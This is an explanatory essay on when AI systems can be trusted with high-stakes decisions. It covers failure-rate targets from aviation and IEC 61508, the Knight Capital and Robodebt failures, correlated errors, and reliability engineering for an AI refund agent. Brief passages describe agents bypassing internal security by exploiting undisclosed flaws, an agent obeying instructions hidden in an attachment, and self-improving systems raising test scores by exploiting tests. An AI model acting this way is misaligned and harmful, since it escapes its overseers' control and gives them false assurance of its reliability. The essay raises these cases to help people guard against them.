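# Trusting AI with high-stakes decisions: the speed and scale of failure

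## Failure rates, exposure and what "bet your life on" means

Engineers say people can bet their lives on a machine when it fails so rarely, or so harmlessly, that they can reasonably depend on it where a mistake could kill. Passengers already rely on aircraft controls and railway signals in this way. AI systems now steer cars and carry out long tasks on computer networks with little supervision. It is harder to establish what would justify the same reliance on them than it was for older machines, because an AI system can act millions of times before anyone looks at the results, and every copy can have the same defect.

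The phrase "bet your life on" is older than the current generation of AI. In *Cyber-Physical Systems Research Charge*, Jeannette Wing (2008) asked a meeting of researchers how to provide "cyber-physical systems they can bet their lives on". A cyber-physical system is a machine in which a computer controls something physical, such as a pacemaker, a robot or a self-driving car. Wing, who then ran the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, repeated the question in a newsletter article, *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2009), where she named money and welfare as well as lives. Later, at Microsoft, she used *Cyber-physical systems you can bet your life on* to describe a problem specific to machine learning. Designers add sensors to reduce a machine's uncertainty about its surroundings, and they use machine learning to interpret the signals. The learned interpretation is only an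 approximation, so it adds new uncertainty.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set the same goal for AI but added a condition. It wanted AI-enabled systems "we can trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so" (DARPA, 2023). A year later, Matt Turek, a DARPA deputy director, phrased the goal as a bet in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). The condition matters because a person can bet on an untested machine and survive, but the bet is sensible only if there were good reasons for it beforehand.

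Neither Wing nor DARPA attached a number to "bet your life on". Wing's slides list "100% reliability" among the things the public expects, but no engineer can promise that. Engineers instead offer a limit on how often a system will fail, and reasons to believe the limit will hold.

### Terms and two formulas

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is the moment the system departs from what it should do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) places the error, an incorrect value or configuration inside the system, between the two. Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools, often over many steps) pays a company's invoices and reads every date in the American order, which is a fault. The fault causes no error until a European supplier sends a bill due on 03/04 and the agent stores the date as 4 March instead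 of 3 April. The failure occurs when the agent pays a late fee that the company never owed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to aircraft makers. By this standard, an agent that freezes has failed, and so has one that carries on and does the wrong thing. Not every failure starts with a broken part. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst accidents, including Chernobyl and the Air France 447 crash, came at least partly from unforeseen interactions among components that each worked to specification.

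Severity is how much harm a failure does. Exposure is the total use of a system across all its copies, measured in the same units as the failure rate, such as flight hours for an aircraft, miles for a car or actions for an agent. Stopping time is the time from the first wrong action to the last. It is the sum of the time taken to detect the problem, decide what to do and halt the system.

The first formula gives the number of failures to expect:

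expected failures = failure rate × exposure

Even a system that fails only once per million actions will fail 1,000 times a day if its copies together take a billion actions a day. To get down to one failure a year at that volume, its makers would have to cut the rate to about one in 365 billion actions. Driving works the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US fatal accident rate at a little over 10 per billion miles, so low that most drivers never have such an accident, but Americans drive so far that about 40,000 people die each year.

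The result is an average. A thousand failures a day could mean a steady trickle, or it could mean a quiet year and then 365,000 failures in one day, when a fault that every copy shares finally shows itself. For an outburst of that sort a second formula gives the damage:

loss from one runaway failure = actions per second × share that do harm × harm of each × stopping time

In a hypothetical company, a group of AI agents performs 500 actions a second. After a bad update, 2 percent of the actions go wrong and cost the company $200 each, a loss of $2,000 a second. If staff need 20 minutes to notice the problem, eight to decide what to do and two to shut the agents down, the company loses $3.6 million. An instant off switch would save only $240,000, because most of the half hour passes before staff notice the problem. The formula assumes that losses accrue at a constant rate. If each wrong action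 sets off others, the rate rises over time, and the total has to be added up second by second.

Engineers usually define risk as severity multiplied by frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that if severity is fixed, bounding the frequency limits the risk. But the severity of a runaway failure grows for as long as the system keeps acting, so a bound on how often such failures begin doesn't limit how severe each one becomes.

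### What critical industries require

Commercial aviation has the best-known numerical targets. The FAA sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a maximum acceptable average probability per flight hour for each class. A failure condition is a state an aircraft can end up in after one or more failures. In the notation below, 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
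|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

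The last figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many. The International Federation of Airworthiness reconstructs it from designers' target of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

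Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same number from the FAA's wording, under which no catastrophic condition should be expected during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. They put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the first formula then gives 0.15 to 1.5 expected occurrences. The aviation target therefore depends on how many hours aircraft fly. An AI model whose copies together ran for many more hours than any aircraft type has flown would need a lower failure rate to meet the same expectation.

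The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and the agency treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. A backup computer running the same faulty program would therefore not count as a separate safeguard. The FAA also wants engineering judgment, because it considers the assumptions and data behind a calculation too uncertain for the calculation alone to show, in general, that a condition is improbable enough. For some dangerous failures that can stay hidden, it accepts a limit on a product much like those above, in which the failure rate is multiplied by the time the failure could go unnoticed. That product should not exceed one in a thousand.

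Cars have no agreed figure of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby first try a target of one death per billion miles, about ten times better than American drivers now manage. At 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt the public would accept it. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with about 3,200 from all traffic. They find a target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible, and that would be at least as strict as the one for aircraft. The target depends on a guess about public reaction, and different guesses can change it by a factor of a hundred.

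IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the common reference for factories, process plants, railways, medical devices and much else. It deals with safety functions. A typical one is opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Each safety function receives one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest (IEC, 2022). Because the level applies to the function, it is imprecise to call a whole machine "SIL 3".

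The standard has two scales. A function in low demand mode has to act no more than once a year, like a smoke alarm in a house, and engineers measure it by the probability that it fails dangerously when something calls on it. A function in high demand mode has to act more often than that, and one in continuous mode keeps the equipment safe as part of normal running. For both of these they count dangerous failures per hour. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the figures from the 2010 edition:

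| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has about 10,000 hours (8,760, to be exact). A function that acts once a year and fails once in 100,000 demands fails about once in a billion hours. The two columns no longer correspond in this way when demands are frequent. An AI system that answered a billion requests a day and failed on one in 100,000 would have a per-demand failure rate from the SIL 4 row but would fail 10,000 times a day. Anyone who applies a number from this standard to an AI system has to say which column it came from.

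Copies of the table also need checking. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Control systems*, gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest probability of failure that anyone may claim for SIL 4 in low demand mode, ten times stricter than the standard's 10⁻⁵. The IEC's overview confirms the standard's figure, because it lists SIL 4 as reducing risk by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The regulator and the standard agree on the hourly scale, where the lowest rate anyone can claim is 10⁻⁹. Where safety depends on an operator taking the right action, the regulator typically assumes one failure in ten demands, and one in a hundred at best, which is no better than SIL 1.

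The four levels exist largely because of systematic failures, which come from wrong specifications, software mistakes and human error rather than wear. According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out, but more complex systems forced them to address systematic failures as well. The IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents that traced 44 percent to the specification and another 15 percent to design and implementation. A flaw in a trained AI model is also systematic, so it is present in every copy of the model rather than appearing at random in one unit.

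A third edition of the standard is nearly ready, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the changes to its scope. The listed changes do not include separate failure targets for AI.

### Assurance and the three strategies

A system can have a low failure rate without anyone having good grounds to believe it does. Engineers call the work of supplying those grounds assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as the process of justifying a claim that failures will stay within some bound, so that it is rational to believe the claim and later experience will very probably confirm it. They welcome the many efforts to make AI more reliable but say that those efforts do not amount to assurance. A developer may halve a model's mistakes without being able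 to say how many remain, which is also DARPA's point about foolishness.

How much assurance a system needs depends on the harm it could do. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak when it supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest at 10⁻⁶ and strong at 10⁻⁹, and they suggest that threats to human existence might require an "exceptional" 10⁻¹². They call these figures speculative, because the right value depends on how many systems are in use, how heavily people use them and what harm they can cause. Testing alone cannot establish strong assurance because it would take far too long, so engineers must also rely on their understanding of how the system works.

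Bloomfield and Rushby explain the three classic strategies for making a system dependable in terms of four states the system can be in: working correctly, in error, failed safely and failed unsafely.

Fault avoidance keeps the system from entering an error state. It relies on careful specification, rigorous design and checks that the finished product matches both. Aircraft software depends mainly on fault avoidance.

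Fault tolerance means expecting errors and designing the system to recover before they cause failures. A second computer may take over from the first, or a separate component called a runtime guard may check actions as they happen and block unsafe ones. This method needs a clear definition of what counts as unsafe, since otherwise the system can't detect the error.

Failure management and resilience deal with errors that get through. The first aim is to bring the system into a safe state, one it can fall back to without doing harm. A faulty train stops, and the operator takes it out of service. If the failure is unsafe and the train crashes, resilience means recovering and adapting, for example by revising the signalling. An airliner at cruising height cannot stop, which is one reason its designers put so much effort into the other two strategies.

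In the formulas, avoidance and tolerance lower the failure rate, while failure management shortens the stopping time or reduces the harm of each wrong action. Most safety-critical designs combine them. The FAA's list of fail-safe techniques includes redundancy, isolation of one system from another, warnings to the crew and limits on the damage a failure can do. The agency notes that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

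Bloomfield and Rushby think fault avoidance cannot currently be the main strategy for AI, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by training and experiment, and nobody understands its inner workings well enough to show that faults are absent. They therefore rely on fault tolerance, using simpler and better understood components to guard against the AI's failures. They recommend resilience where some failures are acceptable and people can learn from them. It does not directly suit a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible. Researchers who hope to establish the safety of the AI itself reject the judgment about fault avoidance, and much of the disagreement over life-critical AI starts there.

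### What a life-critical claim has to state

Suppose a vendor calls an AI agent "99.99 percent reliable". At a billion actions a day, that allows 100,000 failures, and the figure doesn't distinguish a misspelt name from a fatal dose. A reliability claim would need four things before it could support a decision to rely on the agent with lives at stake.

- The failure meant, with its severity. The FAA goes as far as defining "multiple fatalities" as two or more. For an agent that orders medicines, the claim might concern any order that exceeds a safe dose, and it should say whether a missing order counts as well.
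- The operating envelope, meaning the conditions and uses for which the claim holds. Aircraft makers must show that essential equipment works throughout the conditions in the flight manual, turbulence and other expected weather included. For an AI system the envelope would cover the version of the model, the tools it can reach, the tasks people give it and the people who use it. A software update can take the system outside it.
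- The bound, with its unit. One in a million per order, per hour and per patient are three different claims. The expected exposure belongs beside it, so that a reader can work out how many failures to expect in a year.
- The reasons for believing the bound. They may include test results, analysis of the design, a record of past use and the performance of any guards, and a safety case sets them out as a written argument. They have to match the bound in strength. A million orders without a dangerous error would be fair evidence for a limit of one in 100,000, provided the orders were typical of later use, and far too little for a limit of one in a billion.

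## Whether speed and scale make a separate kind of risk

Two systems can fail equally often, yet the worst failure of one can do far more damage than the worst failure of the other. One view is that software that acts very fast, or on very many people, therefore carries a separate risk that failure rates miss. The other is that the usual definition of risk, severity times frequency, already covers it. Either view has to be consistent with two failures that investigators documented in detail. A stockbroker lost $460 million in 45 minutes, and a government demanded money for more than four years using a calculation that had no legal basis.

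### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router named SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US securities regulator's case against the firm, the fault lay in a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, nothing would have stopped Power Peg if it ran, but nobody ran it for seven years, so the fault did no harm in that time.

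In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an older function, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which sent out orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

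In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

That averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the loss depended on share prices as well as time. It is only about $115 per trade, and a broker of Knight's size could have absorbed thousands of mistakes that small. The SEC observed that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

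Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, so Knight had time to prevent the failure, which lasted about half that long. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and nothing connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Instead, engineers searched for the cause while the router kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it,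 which allowed Power Peg to run on those servers too, and the losses grew.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage much more slowly. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover social security benefits it believed it had overpaid. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. But by law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

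Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and properly claimed benefits from January to June. If the employer's record covered the whole tax year, the averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when the person earned nothing. Unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, the government claimed a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

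The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that staff had previously compared tax records with benefit claims but used a mismatch only as a reason to look further, according to its overview as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year they reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone.

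In a 2015 trial, only about 40 percent of the people contacted got in touch, and the computer would apply income averaging to the rest. The inquiry concluded that officials could therefore have expected 60 percent of the planned reviews to produce probably inaccurate debts, as quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had processed.

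The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Over the life of the scheme, the claims averaged about A$770 a minute, far less than Knight lost per minute. Officials could have stopped the scheme in any week and prevented most of what followed.

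The government had reasons to stop the scheme from the beginning. Its lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the department paused the online system to improve it. It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found in April that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The government stopped raising debts based only on averaging in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke the law. Ending the practice therefore took nearly three years after the fault was public knowledge,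 and a failure to detect the fault can't explain that delay.

The inquiry knew of people who died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, June 2026) put Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

### What AI agents add

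Neither failure required an intelligent machine. Knight's router had one narrow job, and Robodebt's central mistake was a division by 26. AI agents can combine the router's speed with Robodebt's reach, and they can take many more kinds of action than either. Their faults are also harder to find, because a trained model has no line of arithmetic like Robodebt's for a lawyer or journalist to inspect. Anyone could check Robodebt's averaging by hand, and the Federal Court of Australia thought its weakness should have been obvious to the people in charge.

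*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists fast operation, complexity and competitive pressure among the conditions that make accidents more likely. It also argues that AI would have more chances to fail than the space shuttle or nuclear power, because people would use it everywhere. In one of its invented scenarios, a company teaches its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face in front of the windscreen. Engineers test the feature by stepping in front of moving taxis, and it works. The company sends the update to every taxi just as several cities cover their buses with a singer's portrait. Every taxi now has the same fault, which testing had not exposed, so they brake sharply whenever they come near a bus and cause thousands of collisions.

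In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) worries more about agents that try to repair things. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when a company's computer systems break down, and to call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he foresees an incident in which the agents misjudge the problem, make it worse and keep trying. The people who finally arrive would then have to understand both the original breakdown and everything the agents did. Knight's engineers made a similar mistake by hand, and agents with permission to act could make the same kind of mistake faster and many times over.

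Hochstein's scenario is a forecast based partly on a real incident at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In that incident, agents pursued their tasks in ways no colleague would have expected, getting past internal security by exploiting software flaws that were not yet publicly known. He takes this as a sign that agents may become harder to predict as they become more capable.

DARPA's guide for university researchers, *AI Forge*, calls for military systems that can act in life-or-death situations faster than traditional human oversight allows. DARPA also warns that checking every action before it happens could cause prohibitive delays at scale, and that some of the most consequential failures build up over many steps. Faults could also pass from one AI system to another, it says, for example when developers train a second system on flawed data generated by the first. Replacing the first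 system would not remove the fault from the second.

### The same average with a different tail

The core of the argument for a separate kind of risk is mathematical. If a million people each make one decision independently, with a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong, the expected number of errors is 10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is about 100, so the total will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. The chance of even 11,000 errors is far below one in a billion.

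Now suppose one AI system makes all one million decisions. It has a 99 percent chance of getting every one right and a 1 percent chance of getting every one wrong because of a shared fault. The expected number of errors is still 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

Most real systems lie between these extremes. Let N be the number of decisions, p the chance that any one is wrong, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the errors in any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. Then:

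standard deviation of the number of errors = √( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

For a million decisions with a 1 percent error rate, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | About 100,000 |

In the middle row, a correlation of 0.01 makes the spread 100 times wider over a million decisions, though it would be hard to notice in a comparison of two. The effect of the correlation grows with the number of decisions, so a weak tendency to err together matters little in a small office but a great deal in a system that serves a country.

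A wider spread matters when many errors at once do more harm than the same errors would separately. Suppose each error costs $1,000 and the company responsible can survive a loss of $50 million. With independent decisions, it pays about $10 million per million decisions and can budget for that. With the all-or-nothing system, it usually pays nothing, but a single failure costs it $1 billion and bankrupts it. If the company makes a million decisions per round, and each round has an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of bankruptcy reaches one half after 69 rounds. Until the failure happens, the AI system has a perfect record, and a buyer who compared past error rates would prefer it to the people.

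People aren't fully independent either. Clerks follow the same manual, and doctors who trained at the same hospital may share its bad habits. Measurement is needed to show how often AI models and their copies make the same errors, and therefore which row of the table a real system is closest to. A shared fault also doesn't have to affect everyone. Robodebt's averaging could be right for people with steady wages but went wrong for those with irregular work, so the errors were concentrated among the people who could least afford a false debt. An average accuracy figure for the whole population would also have hidden that.

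### The case against a separate category

The ordinary definition of risk covers all of this arithmetic. An engineer can treat "all million decisions wrong" as a single failure, with a probability of 1 percent and a severity of a million errors, and judge it unacceptable. Only someone who multiplies the two numbers and then considers the product alone would miss the danger of the all-or-nothing system. Safety engineers have long known about this mistake, and the FAA's rules on severity and independence already guard against it.

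The Knight Capital case also fits this reading. Knight broke an SEC rule, adopted in November 2010, that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and against orders above preset financial limits. The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. In the SEC (2013) announcement of the case, Daniel Hawke, who led the agency's market abuse unit, gave the conventional advice to ask, for each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. On this view, Knight needed to do ordinary safety engineering properly, and treating speed and scale as a separate kind of risk would have added nothing.

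But someone still has to estimate the severity. For an airliner, the number of people on board and near the crash roughly limits it. For Knight's router, it depended on how long it took to stop the router, which a failure rate doesn't include. Knight's own review shows how easily people overlook severity. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

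A developer can fix every copy of a faulty model with a single update, whereas a company that discovers a harmful habit among 10,000 employees must retrain them one by one, and some will slip back. Damage is also easier to trace when it comes from a single rule. The Australian government worked out which debts were based on averaging, and by the time it settled the court case it had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had collected. That took a huge and expensive programme, and it could not undo the distress or the deaths. An update also helps only if it is correct. Knight's attempted repair spread the failure to healthy servers, and in Arnold and Toner's story a safety update introduces the taxis' fault.

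Heavy use also exposes faults sooner. A clerk who made 100 decisions a day would need about 40 working years to encounter a fault that appears once in a million decisions. A system that made a billion decisions a day would produce it every minute and a half. Robodebt's problems became a national scandal within about four months of its full launch, whereas the same mistake by a few officials in scattered offices might have gone unnoticed for decades. This argument is strong for faults that appear at a steady, low rate, but weaker for a fault like Power Peg, which did nothing for years and then appeared at full speed. People can also see a fault and leave it running, as they did with Robodebt.

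Speed can prevent harm as well as cause it. Knight already had a system that automatically stopped some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit. If the firm had connected its router to a similar system, that system would have acted long before any person could. Judging AI only by its worst failures also ignores the harm that people do when AI isn't used. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They consider the cars safer than human drivers, so keeping them off the road leads to injuries that nobody reports as an AI failure.

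The same three researchers also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast its effects arrive. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI system finds it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons. If they are right, AI use will spread slowly where failures would be worst, and institutions will have time to find faults and adapt.

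That would be reassuring about how fast AI comes into use, but much less so about how fast it acts afterwards. Knight spent years building up its trading, then lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Organisations also sometimes move quickly. The minister approved development of the Robodebt proposal in February 2015, a Cabinet committee accepted it the next month, and the department launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its trials.

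Kapoor and colleagues could fairly argue that Robodebt supports them, since better software would not have saved a scheme whose managers ignored their lawyers. They want a broad set of defences besides making the AI itself behave well, and they call society's ability to withstand and recover from failures the most neglected. The Robodebt inquiry similarly recommended a clear way to appeal against automated decisions, access for independent experts to the government's rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit automated decision-making.

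### What turns on the answer

Opponents of a separate category are right that severity and frequency can describe these failures. But that description requires the whole spread of possible losses, and buyers and regulators often receive only the average. The average may be enough for a spelling checker, because its mistakes are small, mostly unrelated and easy to undo. For a system that pays pensions or orders medicines, "99 percent accurate" could describe either the million independent people or the all-or-nothing machine. A useful claim would also give the largest loss that one shared fault could cause and the time needed to stop it.

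It also matters whether each organisation can judge its own deployment alone. A city might have ten hospitals, each using an AI system that is out of action one day in a thousand. Any one hospital can cope with an outage by sending patients to the others. If the ten systems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on a given day is one in 10³⁰. If all ten hospitals use the same model and a shared fault causes every outage, the chance is one in a thousand, which is about one day every three years. Each hospital's test results and safety case could look the same in both situations, so nobody could tell which situation a hospital was in without knowing what the other nine had bought.

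## The case for measuring AI reliability as engineers do

When a machine may fail in unexpected ways, reliability engineers define what counts as a failure, list how it could happen, test the machine under stress, record every failure in service and check whether each repair worked. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that AI systems should go through the same process, and that engineers need no new statistical method to begin. A company can then replace the vague question of whether to trust an AI with narrower questions that it can answer from its own records.

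Many buyers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Pan and colleagues object that average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system can do, whereas reliability is how dependably it does its job over a stated period and under stated conditions.

### Defining failure for an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order, compares it with the refund policy, and pays, refuses or hands the case to an employee.

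The shop first has to decide what counts as a failure. Paying the wrong amount clearly does. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct payment made without a required identity check, since they treat an unacceptable process as a failure even when the outcome is right. They count it as a success when the agent notices that it lacks the information to decide and hands the case to staff. An agent could then earn a perfect record by handing over every case, so the shop should track handovers separately.

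It might sort failures into these classes, with a limit for each:

| Class | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A confusing message, or a refund that arrives a day late | 1 in 100 decisions |
| Major | The wrong amount, or refusal of a refund the shop owed | 1 in 1,000 decisions |
| Severe | Payment to a stranger, or disclosure of another customer's data | 1 in 100,000 decisions |
| Extreme | The same wrong payment to thousands of customers | 1 in 50 years, with a cap on the total loss |

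The last limit has a different unit because a mass failure is one event, however many customers it reaches.

Next, the shop defines the agent's operating envelope. It might restrict the agent to requests in English about orders under $500, with one version of the model, one set of instructions, one refund policy and four software tools. Staff would handle everything else. A narrow envelope makes the agent less useful but any claim about it much easier to test.

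### Listing failures before they happen

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a system could fail, the likely causes, the signs that would reveal each failure and the controls against it. Pan and colleagues drew up a general version for AI with a dozen entries. Four of them, adapted to the refund agent, might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
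| Applies an old refund policy | The shop changed the policy but left the old copy in the agent's files | Errors on test cases with known answers | Rerun the test cases after every policy change |
| Pays twice | The payment system is slow to reply, so the agent tries again | More tool errors and longer runs | Let the payment system reject a repeated order number |
| Follows instructions hidden in an attachment | An attacker put them there | The agent reads text that a person viewing the file can't see | Check each payment with a separate program |
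| Pays a doubtful claim | The agent's stated confidence is too high | Errors in cases where it reported high confidence | Send doubtful cases to staff |

A table like this can miss failures that arise from interactions between working parts. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician follows. They look for failures at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which the agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. The double payment belongs to the second level. The payment system was slow but working, and the agent correctly noticed that it had received no reply, but nothing in the loop checked whether the first payment had gone through.

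### Stress tests and the correction loop

Random testing usually misses the rare conditions that do the most damage, so engineers create them on purpose. Pan and colleagues adopt three ways of doing this from earlier work on AI reliability. For the refund agent, testers could replay a year of requests in a weekend, make the requests harder with odd wording and forged receipts, or disrupt the agent's environment by making the payment system time out.

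The results don't directly give a failure rate in normal use, because the shop also needs to know how often timeouts happen. If one in every 1,000 payments times out and the agent pays twice in 5 percent of timeouts, it would pay twice about once in every 20,000 payments.

Once the agent is in service, the shop watches for signs of trouble, such as a rise in tool errors or in staff overruling the agent. It logs each failure in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Suppose a customer reports a double refund. The shop records the failure's severity, the agent's version and every action the agent took. Engineers trace the cause to the timeout and change the payment system to reject a second payment for the same order. They replay the incident to test the repair, then compare the failure rates before and after the repair.

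Over time these comparisons produce a reliability-growth curve, which shows whether the failure rate falls as engineers find and repair faults. The refund agent's first four months might look like this:

| Month | Refund decisions | Major failures | Failures per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 137 | 0.69 |

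The failure rate fell by about 30 percent a month and dropped below the shop's limit in month 3, though a manager who saw only the third column would think the agent was getting worse. If the rate kept falling at that pace, it would reach one in a million after another 18 months. That isn't guaranteed, because engineers tend to repair the common faults first, and the rarer ones take longer to appear.

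Real data from driverless cars show the same effect. California requires companies that test such cars to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them, from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | Down 2.1%, statistically indistinguishable from no change |
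| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | Up 0.8%, statistically indistinguishable from no change |

Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but its cars drove about 28 times as far, so its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

The simplest calculation gave weak evidence that Waymo was improving, but it assumes that disengagements are independent of one another. If they were, the variance of the monthly counts would be about equal to the expected count. Waymo's variance was twice that, and the evidence of improvement disappeared after Pan and colleagues corrected for the extra variation. They concluded that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress. They also warned that a disengagement isn't a crash, and that a car can do something dangerous without its driver taking over.

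### What changes when the machine is an AI

Pan and colleagues keep the engineers' methods but reinterpret several terms. An agent's exposure may be a count of its tool calls (the actions it takes with its software). A repair may mean retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or tightening a limit on what it can do. After changing the model or its instructions, documents or tools, the shop has to retest whatever the change could affect, because earlier results may no longer hold.

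Repairing an agent by retraining it to recognise forged receipts could also change how it treats honest customers, whereas replacing a worn bearing in a car doesn't normally alter the brakes. Pan and colleagues see a more serious form of this danger in systems that improve themselves, where an update can damage earlier abilities or raise a test score by exploiting the test. They would treat every such update as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. A person would confirm the important updates.

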